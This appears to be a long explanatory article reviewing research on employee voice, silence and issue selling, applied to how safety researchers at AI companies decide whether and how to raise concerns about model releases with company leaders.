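# Raising safety concerns with company leaders: issue selling, employee voice and silence

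## What issue selling, voice and silence are

In most organisations, the people who first notice a risk do not decide what happens next. *Investigating voice in action teams* (Krenz and Burtscher, 2020) gives the example of a nurse who sees a surgeon about to cut into the wrong leg and whose only real means of stopping it is to speak. A safety researcher at an AI company is often in a similar position. The researcher may know that a test for a dangerous capability was too weak to rule it out, while the executives who decide whether to release the model have never looked at the test and have many other matters to deal with that week.

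Management scholars have studied this gap in two largely separate literatures. One, on employee voice and silence, covers when people tell someone more powerful what they know and when they keep it to themselves. The other, on issue selling, covers how people below the top of an organisation get senior managers to pay attention to an issue and influence how those managers understand it.

### Voice and silence

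The economist Albert Hirschman gave "voice" its technical sense in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), where he wrote mainly about the customers of a declining organisation. A dissatisfied customer can leave (exit) or complain in the hope of getting things put right (voice). Loyalty is the attachment that delays exit and makes complaint more likely. *Toward an Integration of Research on Employee Voice* (Wilkinson, Barry and Morrison, 2020) traces how later scholars applied the idea to employees and then diverged. Industrial relations scholars, who study unions, works councils and grievance procedures, stayed close to Hirschman. They see voice as a way for workers to press interests that differ from the employer's, and quitting as the alternative. After a 1998 paper by Linn Van Dyne and Jeffrey LePine, organisational behaviour scholars, who study individuals at work, came to treat voice as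 something an employee chooses to do to improve matters, with silence as the alternative.

Most research on why individuals speak up belongs to organisational behaviour, where the standard definition of voice comes from Elizabeth Morrison's review *Employee Voice and Silence* (2014). The review defines voice as "informal and discretionary communication" of ideas, concerns, opinions or information about problems at work, addressed to someone who might be able to act and meant to bring about improvement. A researcher who files a required evaluation report therefore exercises voice only by adding something unasked, such as a concern that the evaluation was too easy to pass. Grumbling to a colleague at the next desk does not count. Morrison's later review of 158 papers kept the definition narrow, excluding talk that goes only to peers and disclosures to outside bodies, according to a summary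 in The Field Guide's *Employee Voice and Silence*.

Silence means withholding a concern or idea that one could have raised. Craig Pinder and Karen Harlos, in a 2001 definition that appears in *Silence in Organizations*, specify that it is withheld from people "perceived to be capable of effecting change or redress". By that definition, a researcher who tells colleagues at lunch about a botched test, but tells nobody with authority over it, is still silent.

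People may also say nothing because they have no concerns. *Walking the Plank* (Noort, Reader and Gillespie, 2019) therefore classifies people facing a hazard by whether they are concerned and whether they speak. Only those who are concerned and keep quiet are withholding anything. The distinction matters when a manager takes a quiet meeting as a sign that all is well, or when a researcher counts every quiet person as a case of silence.

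Voice and silence are separate behaviors, not opposite ends of one scale. The Field Guide highlights a 2021 study by Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan that combined a meta-analysis (a pooling of earlier results) with a six-month panel of employees. It found that voice depended most on perceived impact, the belief that speaking up will change something, while silence depended most on psychological safety, the belief that one can speak up without punishment or humiliation. The same person can therefore be outspoken on several subjects and hold back on another.

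In 2012, Liang, Farh and Farh introduced a distinction between promotive and prohibitive voice. Promotive voice suggests an improvement, such as a faster way to run evaluations. Prohibitive voice warns of a harmful practice or a risk, such as a plan to ship a model before the evaluations are finished. The two kinds have different causes and different effects on the speaker. The Field Guide reports that prohibitive voice raises the speaker's anxiety, while promotive voice raises pride. Safety concerns are nearly always prohibitive, but Wilkinson and colleagues report that organisational behaviour scholars have concentrated on suggestions for improvement. The gap is wider still for misconduct, because the standard questionnaires don't cover raising fraud or harassment, and Morrison, in a later review, calls ethical voice the field's biggest blind spot.

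Escalation and whistleblowing are closely related to voice. Escalation is taking a concern to a higher or different authority after the first recipient has not resolved it. Whistleblowing is disclosing suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it, often a regulator or other outside body. Organisational behaviour scholars generally study whistleblowing as a separate subject, whereas industrial relations scholars count the legal provisions for it among the means by which employees get heard. An employee can move from one act to the next over a single concern, first mentioning it to a manager, then sending a memo to the manager's superior, then perhaps reporting it outside the company.

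Industrial relations scholars object that the organisational behaviour definition recognises only speech that management would welcome, because it assumes that employee and employer want the same thing. Morrison defends the definition but concedes part of the point. The objection has some force for AI safety. A researcher who asks for a release to wait is asking the company to give up money and perhaps its lead over a competitor, and not everyone in the meeting will see that as an "improvement". Hirschman's older account, in which a person objects to a state of affairs, fits this case better. Morrison's definition still describes the behaviour that researchers have measured, so it is the one to keep in mind when reading their results.

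### Issue selling

Speaking up does not by itself resolve a concern. In 1977 two airliners collided on a runway in Tenerife, killing 583 people. The cockpit recording shows that one of them was already rolling for take-off when its flight engineer asked whether the other was clear of the runway. The captain answered that it was and carried on. Krenz and Burtscher observe that commentators have treated the case as a lesson about the engineer's lack of assertiveness and hardly ever as one about the captain. They say voice research likewise tends to study the speaker and neglect the recipient. A manager can also endorse a concern, meaning agree that it deserves support, and then do nothing.

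Issue selling means trying to get someone powerful to take up an issue. Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford set out the idea in a 1993 article, *Selling Issues to Top Management*, which starts from the fact that senior managers can attend to only a few of the issues that might occupy them. A test result or a change in the market becomes "strategic" only when the people at the top come to see it as affecting the organisation's performance or survival. For this they often depend on people lower down, who have their own view of what it means and who choose whether to raise it, with whom, and in what words. What reaches the agenda therefore depends partly on who sells it and how, and a serious problem can lose its place to a smaller one with a more skilled advocate.

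Dutton and Ashford divided the seller's work into packaging the issue and then selling it to the decision-maker. Packaging includes framing, which means choosing whether to present the issue as, for example, a legal duty, a business risk, a moral wrong or an opportunity. Later researchers catalogued the moves sellers make, and the most influential of these studies was of a hospital.

The premise that no issue is strategic by nature is a claim about what leaders pay attention to, not about whether a danger exists. A model that could help someone make a weapon has that ability whether or not an executive committee has discussed it.

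Vacquier, Garreau and Dameron (2024), in *The Construction of A Strategic Issue*, think the packaging-then-selling account is too simple. They interviewed 42 middle managers, in sectors from agri-food to energy and the media, about issues the managers had tried to sell. On their reading, the managers developed the case for treating an issue as strategic by trying out fragments of a story in informal conversations with people they were close to. They presented a coherent version to the decision-maker in a formal setting only later. This seems right for a business proposal, whose value is largely a matter of interpretation, but it applies less completely to a safety concern, because part of the question, such as whether the company ran the test it said it would run, has a factual answer before anyone discusses it.

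Voice research and issue-selling research cover different stages of the same process. Voice research mostly covers events up to the point when someone speaks up. Of the 26 studies of high-risk teams that Krenz and Burtscher reviewed, 23 treated voice as the outcome to explain. Issue-selling research usually starts once someone has decided to push an issue, and examines what they did and whether it worked. The sellers tend to be managers, and those in Vacquier and colleagues' sample were one to four levels below general management. Issue-selling research rarely includes people who thought about raising an issue and dropped it.

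A safety researcher needs both issue-selling and voice research. Advice on framing is of little use to someone who has concluded that raising a concern would be pointless or would get them fired, and it comes mostly from people who had already decided that the risk was acceptable. Voice research is more useful for deciding whether to speak up, but much less useful a month later, when an executive has agreed with the concern and the release date hasn't changed.

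### Safety frameworks and who decides under them

A safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when a model has them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, was an early one; OpenAI has its Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework. The company usually names dangerous capabilities, such as serious help with making biological weapons, describes a threshold for each, tests its models against the thresholds, and commits to having certain safeguards in place before it releases a model that crosses one. A framework obligation is anything the company says it will do under the policy, such as running a test, applying a safeguard or recording a decision. Staff run the tests and write up the results. Typically an internal safety group or a designated officer reviews the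 results and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a few senior leaders decide, with some oversight from the board. The companies write these policies themselves and can revise them, and the wording often leaves room for argument about whether a model has crossed a threshold. A researcher who believes the company has not met an obligation therefore usually has to persuade somebody, even if the text supports the researcher's view.

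### The kinds of evidence and their weak points

Most of what scholars know about raising concerns comes from outside AI companies. They have used several methods, which go wrong in different ways.

Much issue-selling research relies on people's memories of episodes. Vacquier and colleagues had good reason to interview people after the event, because selling an issue can take months or years and a finished episode has a known outcome. But they interviewed only the sellers, so even their evidence of how decision-makers received the issue comes from the sellers. A manager who knows that the pitch succeeded will also be tempted to credit whatever tactic came just before. The hospital study shares this weakness.

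Surveys reach far more people, and the largest in Krenz and Burtscher's review had 1,751 respondents in aviation. But some researchers used validated scales while others used a single question they wrote themselves, and about a third of the 26 studies did not define voice, so two surveys on "speaking up" may have measured different things. A more serious problem is that surveys ask people to report whether they spoke up, and most would like to look brave. Noort and colleagues estimate that 76% of academic work on safety voice relies on such self-reports. They note the irony that these studies "request people to speak up about whether they remained silent".

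Experiments don't rely on participants' memories, though some rely on their imagination. In the simplest form, the vignette, participants read a scenario and say what they would do. Noort and colleagues instead observed behaviour by staging a hazard in the laboratory, a walk across an apparently weak wooden plank, and recording whether participants raised a concern. They ran three studies, with 129, 69 and 75 people. Changing how risky the situation seemed changed how people spoke up, which is evidence of cause that surveys cannot provide. Participants' own reports of whether they had spoken up also repeatedly failed to match their observed behaviour, which is the best single reason to discount survey findings somewhat. However, there was no boss in the laboratory, and participants weren't risking a promotion or a friendship. Simulations with working professionals, which made up 12 of Krenz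 and Burtscher's 26 studies, are closer to real life, but no real patient is at risk in them.

Cockpit voice recordings preserve what people said in real danger, whom they said it to, and what answer they got. Noort and colleagues write that voice is hard to observe in natural settings, that these recordings are a rare exception, and that few researchers have used them to study it. The recordings cannot capture doubts that a first officer never voiced. Those that become public also come mostly from flights that ended badly, so there are few cases for comparison in which the captain listened.

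Field studies, in which researchers observe people at their ordinary work or compare real teams, should be the best evidence, but they are the scarcest. Krenz and Burtscher found one. People speak up rarely and briefly, so an observer may wait a long time to see it. People also behave differently when someone is watching, and the observer usually cannot tell whether a silent person is worried but holding back or noticed nothing. When researchers find that teams with more voice have fewer accidents, a good manager may be the cause of both.

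Of the 26 studies in that review, 22 came from healthcare, two from aviation and two from the military. A surgical team may have only seconds to convince someone standing at the table, whereas a decision to release a model can take weeks and involve documents and several layers of review. Findings about fear of a superior probably apply fairly well to an AI company, but findings about how to word a ten-second warning probably apply less well.

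## Why people who see a risk stay silent

Some employees who notice a danger say nothing because they expect to lose something by speaking up, such as a promotion, a friendship or the job itself, or because they expect it to make no difference. Researchers usually call these reasons fear and futility. *Associations between burnout, employee silence and voice* (Lainidi, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) calls silence out of fear "defensive" and silence out of futility "acquiescent". One person can have both reasons, but the two need different remedies, because a promise that nobody will suffer for raising a concern does not help someone who expects managers to ignore it.

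### The reasons employees give

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 part-time MBA students who worked full-time in finance, consulting, pharmaceuticals, advertising and other industries. Thirty-four of them (85%) described at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an issue with a superior even though they thought it important. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up at work, so at least a third of the sample had held back on an important issue despite being generally comfortable speaking up.

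Interviewees most often avoided raising concerns about the competence or performance of a colleague or boss (37.5%), followed by problems in how the organisation worked (35%). Ethical or fairness issues came up in 20% of interviews. One man at a non-profit said that when there were holes in the research process, staff generally didn't tell the project directors. A safety researcher who thinks an evaluation was too weak is in a similar position, because the concern is also a criticism of whoever designed it.

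When asked why they had kept quiet, 30% of people said they feared being seen as a troublemaker, tattletale or complainer, and 27.5% feared damaging a relationship. Another reason, given by 25%, was that speaking up would be futile. Retaliation, such as losing a job or a promotion, worried 22.5%, and 20% didn't want to upset or embarrass somebody else. Most people gave more than one reason, so these groups overlap, and the percentages don't measure how much each reason mattered.

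People in these interviews mostly feared what others would think of them, and only sometimes feared dismissal. One consultant said she worried not about promotion but about whether she would "become an outcast in the family." Milliken and colleagues suggest that a bad reputation could also harm a career. Coworkers trust a "troublemaker" less and leave that person out of discussions. Without information and cooperation, the person does worse work, which then seems to confirm the label. They call this explanation speculative, but safety researchers are exposed to this risk because they often depend on other teams for access to a model or early notice of a release.

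The people who described speaking up as futile sounded more tired than frightened. One man in the entertainment industry said of his superiors, "If they are not hearing – how hard do you push?"

The list of reasons is more useful than the 85% figure, which is a poor estimate for workers in general. The sample was small and fairly young, people with a story to tell may have been more eager to volunteer, and the interviewees relied on memory. Milliken and colleagues expect that any wish to look good would have led people to under-report silence, since MBA students like to think of themselves as able to speak up.

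### Fear and futility as separate causes

Interviews can show that people mention both fear and futility, but not whether each independently keeps people silent. Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021) addressed this with a meta-analysis and a panel study in *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*. Drawing on motivation research, they distinguished a system that moves people towards rewards from one that moves them away from threats, and expected voice to belong mainly to the first and silence to the second. On this account, warning of a danger belongs to the first system because the speaker takes a personal risk to protect the group.

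*Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, a meta-analysis of 162 papers, found a corrected correlation of only −0.15 between voice and silence, which means that they share about 2% of their variation. Perceived impact accounted for 67% of the explained variation in voice, and psychological safety for 28%. For silence, psychological safety accounted for 85% and perceived impact for 11%. These percentages are shares of the variation that the predictors explained together, not of all the variation in voice or silence.

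The correlation can be this weak because the studies add up behaviour over many issues. Over six months, an employee who raises six concerns and withholds four would score higher on both voice and silence than a colleague who raises one and withholds one.

All of this evidence is correlational. The panel study improves on a one-off survey because Sherf and colleagues could check the order of events. They found that voice and silence did not predict later perceived impact or safety, which counts against the idea that people first keep quiet and then adopt beliefs to justify it. The study doesn't rule out a common cause, such as a good manager who makes people feel both safer and more influential.

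This is also somewhat at odds with the interviews, in which a quarter of people gave futility as a reason for silence. People who have given up on being heard may stop thinking of their concerns as something they are withholding, so they would report little voice without reporting much silence. In that case, managers would be wrong to take comfort from a low silence score.

Fear may do more to hold back safety concerns than the averages across studies indicate. The Field Guide notes that Liang, Farh and Farh found psychological safety more closely linked to prohibitive voice (warning of problems) than to promotive voice (suggesting improvements). The averages come mostly from research on suggestions.

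Futility may be a more common reason for silence than fear, but this is less certain than some practical advice implies. In *Encouraging Voice Over Time*, a column for organisational psychologists, Rosen writes that "some evidence suggests apathy may be more common than fear", citing a 2022 meta-analysis of employee silence by Hao and colleagues. Such a meta-analysis mainly pools correlations, which show how closely silence is associated with a belief, not how many people hold it. The answer also depends a good deal on how narrowly fear is defined. In the interviews by Milliken and colleagues, futility was slightly more common than fear of retaliation, but fear was well ahead when it included worries about being labelled negatively or damaging relationships.

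Low status probably makes people more likely to stay silent. NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up* describes three studies by Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan: a laboratory experiment, a survey of healthcare workers and a survey of employees across many industries. The researchers found that a sense of powerlessness played a key role in silence. People with little power have good reason to expect that speaking up will achieve less and that they will be less protected if they do, which may be why junior staff so often hold back on matters they understand better than anyone else.

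### A toy calculation

Morrison's 2014 review, as The Field Guide summarises it, describes the choice to speak as depending on two judgements: whether speaking will change anything, and whether it will rebound on the speaker. A simple formula shows how they interact. A person speaks up if

p × B > q × C

where p is the chance that speaking up has an effect, B is the benefit if it does, q is the chance of punishment and C is the cost of that punishment to the speaker.

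These numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. Suppose the benefit of speaking up is 100 if it has an effect, and the harm of being punished for it is 50. A researcher who sees a 1% chance of effect and a 20% chance of punishment expects a benefit of 1 and a harm of 10, and so keeps quiet. If the company cuts the chance of punishment to 5%, the expected harm falls to 2.5, which is still more than the expected benefit, so the researcher still keeps quiet.

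Raising a concern takes time and effort even when nobody minds, because the researcher has to check the evidence, write it up and sit through the meetings. The formula leaves this out, so with no chance of punishment it would misleadingly favour speaking, however slim the chance of having an effect. Counting the effort as a fixed 3 against speaking gives the results below.

| Toy case | Chance of effect | Chance of punishment | Expected benefit | Expected cost plus effort | Result |
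|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear and futility | 1% | 20% | 1 | 13 | Silent |
| Fear removed | 1% | 0% | 1 | 3 | Silent |
| Fear unchanged, better chance of effect | 15% | 20% | 15 | 13 | Speaks |
| Fear removed, better chance of effect | 15% | 0% | 15 | 3 | Speaks |

If the researcher is afraid, speaking is worthwhile only when the chance that it will have an effect is above 13%. Without fear, the threshold drops to 3%. Removing fear therefore changes the behaviour only of people who put the chance between 3% and 13%. People who put it lower would still stay silent.

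A researcher who is staying silent about a concern can ask themselves whether they would report it through a channel that truly hid their identity. If they would, they are mainly afraid. If they still wouldn't bother, they think speaking up is futile and need evidence that leaders act on what they hear.

The result depends heavily on B, the benefit. If the researcher thinks the concern bears on a catastrophe and sets B at 10,000, even a 1% chance of having an effect is worth 100, far more than the 13 the researcher expects to lose by speaking up. By this calculation, anyone who takes catastrophic risk seriously should speak up even when the chance of having an effect is very small. People who believe this and still say nothing may be treating a small chance as zero. They may also be saving their credibility for a concern that leaders are more likely to act on. The formula leaves this out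 because it covers only one concern at a time. Saving credibility can be sensible, but people can also use it to justify staying silent every time.

The formula also treats p and q as independent, but in practice they are often correlated. A manager who punishes people for bad news is unlikely to act on it. The researcher's estimates may also be wrong. Milliken and colleagues cite research showing that frightened people more readily recall information that fits their fear, and so may overestimate the danger.

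### Unspoken rules

Many people never make such a calculation. *Implicit Voice Theories* (Detert and Edmondson, 2011) reported four studies, which began with interviews in a large corporation and then used surveys to test how widely the findings held. Detert and Edmondson found that employees were reluctant to offer even suggestions that would plainly help the company. They traced this reluctance to "implicit voice theories", which are beliefs people take for granted about when speaking up is risky or inappropriate.

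They identified five such beliefs, for which Agility Visual gives sample wordings. One is that whoever helped create a process will take offence at suggestions for changing it. Another is that nobody should raise a problem without solid data or a clear solution. Employees also believe they should not bypass their boss by speaking up in front of people higher up, or embarrass their boss in front of the group by raising a problem without warning. The last belief is that speaking up harms a career.

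The rule against speaking up without solid data or a solution is probably the most harmful one for safety work. A researcher may have good grounds for thinking that a test understated what a model can do, but have no better test to offer because building one would take weeks. Waiting for solid data can mean waiting until after the release. The rule against bypassing the boss is a problem because an AI company's safety framework may give the decision to an executive several levels up. The researcher would then feel it improper to raise the concern with the person who most needs to hear it.

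These beliefs are often sensible rules of thumb, since some managers do resent surprises in meetings, but people apply them to managers they have never tested. The Field Guide, summarising Morrison's review, describes them as learned early in life and as taking effect however approachable a particular manager is. They don't always feel like fear. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes Detert and Edmondson's observation that "voice seems risky because it seems wrong or out of place". A researcher following such a rule could honestly deny being afraid of anyone and explain the silence as good manners.

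The measured link between the five beliefs and speaking up depends partly on who reports the behaviour. Starbuck (2016), in *Managing Insidious Barriers to Upward Communication in Organizations*, tested whether the beliefs were related to how much employees spoke up to their leaders. Two tests were significant when supervisors rated the employees' voice, and more were significant when employees rated their own. People who believe that speaking up is dangerous may describe themselves as quieter than their supervisors find them. The dissertation found associations but did not show that the beliefs caused the silence.

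### How silence grows in groups

Most people dislike giving bad news, even when they are not to blame for it. Psychologists have called this the mum effect since a 1970 paper by Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser. Hierarchy seems to make it worse. Milliken and colleagues cite several studies in which subordinates played down negative information when reporting to superiors. People who wanted promotion and didn't trust their boss seemed to do this most, though Milliken and colleagues note that the evidence on this point is inconsistent.

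A warning can fail to reach the top even when no manager is especially timid. If it has to pass through four managers and each has an 80% chance of passing it on intact, it reaches the top intact about 41% of the time. Managers pass on good news more readily, so executives get a picture that is too favourable and have no easy way of noticing.

Employees also learn from each other to stay silent. Of the 34 people in the interview study who had held back, 26 said colleagues knew about the issue and were uncomfortable raising it too. Some had spoken up and regretted it, but others had only watched colleagues do so. One woman in financial services knew that a colleague had raised the same matter and that the boss had told them to expect nothing more, and she concluded that she would get nowhere and look bad as well. A single harsh response can therefore silence people who have never raised a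 concern with that manager themselves.

Shared knowledge of a problem can also keep people silent, much as in the bystander effect, where each witness to an emergency leaves it to the others to help. *The voice bystander effect* (Hussain, Shu and colleagues, 2019) reports three studies of this effect at work. A survey of 132 employees and 25 managers at a Fortune 500 company found that employees were less willing to raise a problem if they thought their colleagues also knew about it. The survey shows only a correlation, but a laboratory experiment on 163 undergraduates working in a hierarchy and an online scenario experiment with 440 US workers supported the same conclusion. The Institute for PR, which summarised the studies, adds that people were even less willing when their colleagues had a better relationship with the manager.

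This is a different cause from fear or a sense of futility. Maryland Smith Research's *The Science of Open Secrets at Work* (2019) reports that the result held in all three studies after the researchers controlled for whether participants felt safe and whether they thought speaking up would make a difference. Someone can believe a warning would be safe and effective and still leave it to a colleague.

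Suppose, in the toy calculation, that five researchers know an evaluation was too weak. Each sees a 15% chance that speaking up will have an effect, and their fear is unchanged, so each would speak if they were the only one who knew. But each also thinks there is an 80% chance that one of the other four will raise the problem. The expected benefit of speaking then falls from 15 to 3, well below the 13 that each expects to lose by speaking, so all five keep quiet and management doesn't hear about the problem from any of them. The calculation assumes that a second warning adds nothing, which is usually false, because managers can dismiss one objector more easily than several. A researcher who hears "everyone knows about that" should find out who has told the person responsible.

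Nokia is a well-known case of employees withholding bad news in a company hierarchy. In 2016, Timo Vuori and Quy Huy published a study of how the company lost its lead in smartphones between 2005 and 2010, based on 76 interviews with top and middle managers, engineers and outside experts. In their account, top managers feared competitors and shareholders, and pressed their subordinates for results without fully explaining how serious the threat was. Middle managers mainly feared their superiors and peers, so they shared less bad news. As a result, top managers overestimated what Nokia's technology could do and neglected the long-term investment it needed.

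Vuori and Huy studied Nokia's failure after the event, when everyone involved had reason to explain it in a way that reflected well on themselves. The case can't show how often fear produces this outcome, and Nokia had other problems. But the mechanism is plausible at an AI company. Executives worried about a rival's next model may press for a release date without meaning to discourage safety concerns, and their staff may still conclude that it's a bad time to raise one.

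### Technology and AI staff

Software workers who notice a problem may lack the power to fix it. For *It's About Power* (2023), David Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 people in the software industry and interviewed 21 about their ethical concerns. Participants decided for themselves what counted as an ethical concern, and their answers ranged from simple bugs to doubts about whether their industry should exist. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their concerns, and personal insecurity and their employers' incentives limited what they tried. Widder and colleagues conclude that training people to spot ethical issues is not enough unless they also have more power, including collective power, to act on them. The study describes people's experiences but doesn't measure how much each obstacle contributed.

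For *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), Olson, Fischer and colleagues surveyed 217 software practitioners from more than 100 companies. A little over half (123) said that their employer's software raised ethical issues. Of these people, 19% said they rarely or never gave their views to more senior colleagues, and 25% said they could rarely or never intervene. Among those who answered a question about results, 27% said their views rarely or never influenced the final product. These figures are compatible with the 85% in the interviews by Milliken and colleagues, who asked whether people had ever held back, not how often.

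People who gave their views more often also tended to report that those views had influenced the product. The rank correlation was 0.585 on a scale from −1 to 1, which is fairly strong for a survey of this kind. This fits the finding by Sherf and colleagues that voice is associated with perceived impact, and suggests that people keep speaking up when it has worked before. But the survey asked about both at the same time and relied on respondents' own judgement of their influence. People who speak up more also have more chances to influence the product, and a receptive manager could increase both how often they speak up and how much influence they have.

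The survey also gives some evidence on commercial pressure. Of the 22 respondents who said that meeting a release deadline was the main consideration when their company developed new features, 14 said this interfered with attention to ethical issues, but the group is too small to generalise from. Women were more likely than men to say they shared their views with senior colleagues, although less powerful people might be expected to be quieter. The two largest groups in the sample were white men from richer countries and Black women from poorer ones, so Olson and colleagues could not cleanly separate gender from race or country.

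Most of the concerns in that survey were about privacy, accessibility and similar matters. Research on AI companies' safety frameworks has only begun to consider silence. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) propose that outside reviewers check whether companies follow their own frameworks, and they list self-censorship by employees among the practical obstacles. They also cite earlier work suggesting that employees may tell a reviewer about compliance problems they have kept from senior management. Both could happen in the same company, because a reviewer has no power over anyone's promotion, but an employee may doubt that an anonymous remark about a test will stay anonymous when only three people worked on it. Homewood and colleagues drew on experience with audits in other industries and did not measure how AI staff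 behave.

Pay is also one feature of AI companies that could make silence more likely than in an ordinary firm. Staff often receive much of their pay as equity that vests over several years, and people who lose their jobs usually lose the unvested part. This raises C in the toy calculation. A 5% chance of losing 200 counts as much as a 20% chance of losing 50, so staff could be frightened even at a company that rarely punishes anyone. Equity also gives employees a financial interest in a successful release, although it is hard to know how much this affects what they say.

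Confidentiality terms have a less direct effect. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI's exit agreements barred departing employees from criticising the company, and that those who refused to sign risked losing equity they had already earned. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised for the equity provision, and the company said it would not enforce it. The following month 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most from OpenAI, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It said that broad confidentiality agreements prevented them from voicing concerns except to the companies that might be failing to address them.

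Terms of this kind restrict what people say to outsiders, so a researcher can usually still tell a manager that a test was inadequate. But the terms may also discourage employees from raising concerns internally. An executive who knows that a concern can't leave the company has less reason to deal with it, and employees who realise this will expect less from raising it. Staff may also read a broad agreement as a sign of how the company treats criticism. They may have drawn their own conclusions in the same way when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, whatever the real reason was.

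Public testimony about self-censorship at AI companies comes mainly from people who eventually spoke, many of them after leaving. This testimony is a poor guide to how many of their colleagues are still withholding concerns, and to whether those colleagues stay silent out of fear or because they no longer expect an answer.

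## Judging whether leaders will listen and what speaking up may cost

People usually rely on a general feeling about the company to judge whether leaders will act on a concern and how they themselves may suffer for raising it. That feeling is often wrong. Research on managers and their staff gives some idea of what to look at instead, and a researcher with a concern can see much of it before speaking up.

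### What people look for before raising an issue

Dutton, Ashford and colleagues (1997), in *Reading the wind*, reported two studies of what middle managers consider when deciding whether to sell an issue to top management. In the first, the signs of a favourable context that managers named most often were top management's willingness to listen and a supportive culture. The unfavourable signs were fear of negative consequences, downsizing and uncertainty. At an AI company, a reorganisation that leaves nobody sure who approves releases would probably also be an unfavourable sign.

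The second study examined image risk, the danger that raising an issue will make the seller look bad to people whose opinion matters. Managers thought this risk was highest when the seller broke the company's norms for raising issues, sold the issue in a politically vulnerable way, or had a distant relationship with top management. A researcher can't do much about distance in the short term, but can learn the norms. Some companies expect a written document before any meeting, while in others a long unsolicited memo looks like an accusation. The easiest way to learn the norms is to ask someone whose concern got a hearing how they raised it.

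Dutton and colleagues studied what managers believed about their companies, and managers can be wrong about whether top leaders will listen. The results are good evidence of what discourages people from speaking up, but weaker evidence of what happens to those who do.

The risk is greater when colleagues disagree about whether the issue deserves attention. In *Out on a climb*, Ashford, Rothbard and colleagues (1998) studied one such issue, gender equity, using responses from more than a thousand female managers and structural equation modelling, which tests several proposed relationships at once. Women who felt supported by the organisation and had a warm, trusting relationship with the key decision-makers thought they were more likely to succeed in raising the issue and less likely to damage their image. Norms that favoured issue selling also made the image risk seem smaller. Women were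 more willing to raise the issue when they thought success was more likely or the risk to their image was lower.

Individual differences between the women did not predict their willingness to speak up. This gives managers a reason to doubt that a team is quiet because its members are quiet people. But Ashford and colleagues measured stated willingness, not behaviour.

Some of the same researchers later published *Red Light, Green Light* (Dutton and colleagues, 2002). They first collected the cues that female managers noticed when they considered raising gender equity, such as demographic patterns, the qualities of top managers and how exclusive the culture felt, and then varied these cues in an experiment. An exclusive culture had the strongest effect on willingness to raise the issue.

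Gender equity and AI safety are different subjects, but someone who raises either can get a reputation as a campaigner, and some colleagues will think the problem is exaggerated. It is also fairly easy to see whether an exclusive group makes the decisions. A safety team that learns a release date from the company-wide announcement is outside that group, whatever the organisation chart shows.

### Which leaders matter, and what to look for in them

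The direct boss is the obvious person to assess. Detert and Burris (2007), in *Leadership Behavior and Employee Voice*, compared two ways a boss might encourage voice. One was openness, which means showing that input is welcome. The other was transformational leadership, which means inspiring people with a vision of change. They surveyed 3,149 servers, cooks and hosts in a restaurant chain about their general managers, then followed 223 shift managers over ten months.

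Both kinds of leadership were associated with more voice in the first study. In the second, once Detert and Burris controlled for how much people had spoken up before, only openness was associated with more voice. Psychological safety fully accounted for that link. Leadership explained an extra 6% of the variation in voice in the first study and 2% in the second, where the figure was 8% without the control for earlier voice. Detert and Burris suggest that these modest effects may be near the lower bound, because restaurant staff can take their skills to "the store down the street", and a boss's openness may matter more to people who are tied to their firm.

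AI researchers are probably somewhere in between. Rival companies want their skills, but unvested equity gives them a reason to stay, and anyone who wants to study the most capable models has only a few employers to choose from.

The weaker result for transformational leadership is relevant to AI companies, whose chief executives often speak with feeling about the technology's dangers. A leader who inspires people about a mission can still be hard to contradict, and an objection to a release may sound like a lack of faith in the mission. Detert and Burris write that some transformational behaviours can seem "both empowering and confining". In the second study, poorer performers' predicted level of speaking up fell as their boss's transformational leadership rose.

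Managers' doubts about their own competence also affect how they respond when employees speak up. Nathanael Fast, Ethan Burris and Caroline Bartel tested this in *Managing to Stay in the Dark* (2014), with a field study at a multinational oil and gas company and an experiment. Managers who felt less able to do their job asked for less input, and their staff spoke up less. In the experiment, making people less confident in their ability as managers made them more averse to an employee's input, and defensiveness explained much of the effect. A strong scientist who has just taken charge of sixty people may therefore react badly to a warning for reasons unrelated to its content. One such reaction isn't enough to conclude that the manager doesn't care about safety.

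An employee's direct boss often can't resolve a concern. *Speaking Up to Higher-Ups* (Detert and Treviño, 2010) draws on 89 interviews in four units of a large high-tech company, chosen as pairs that had scored high and low on a company survey about speaking up. When employees explained their beliefs about voice, they mentioned "skip-level" leaders, those two to five levels above them, nearly as often as their immediate boss. These beliefs came partly from stories and partly from direct contact, because senior managers regularly deal with people several levels down when they gather information and allocate resources.

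With an immediate boss, employees mentioned futility about 1.8 times as often as fear, usually because the boss seemed unable to act. With skip-level leaders, fear was the larger concern, and employees who thought speaking up was futile expected the leader to be uninterested. A boss who lacks the authority to act may still be willing to take a concern to someone who has it, so it makes sense to ask the boss to do that. With an uninterested executive, it makes sense to explain first why the concern matters.

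Detert and Treviño concluded that the level of management that matters most to a unit is the one that can resolve its main uncertainties. In manufacturing this was the plant director, and in research and development it was the divisional leader. For a team that tests models, the main uncertainty may be how long it gets with the final version before release. If the head of product sets the release date, the team needs to know how open that person is to concerns, as well as how open the head of safety is.

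Speaking to the wrong person may even do some harm. Detert, Burris and colleagues (2013), in *Voice Flows to and around Leaders*, studied credit unions and found that units did better when people spoke up to the leader who could act, and worse when they spoke up to coworkers with little power to change anything. People may talk more among themselves in units that are already in trouble, so the talk may not be the cause. Still, if someone spends a month making the case to teammates who already agree, the person who controls the schedule hears nothing during that time.

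### What speaking up does to a person's standing

Managers seem to give lower performance ratings to people who challenge them. Burris (2012), in *The risks and rewards of speaking up*, compared challenging voice, which seeks to change an accepted policy or practice, with supportive voice, which defends one. In data on store managers and their supervisors from 281 restaurants, people who challenged more got worse ratings, and people who supported existing practice got better ones.

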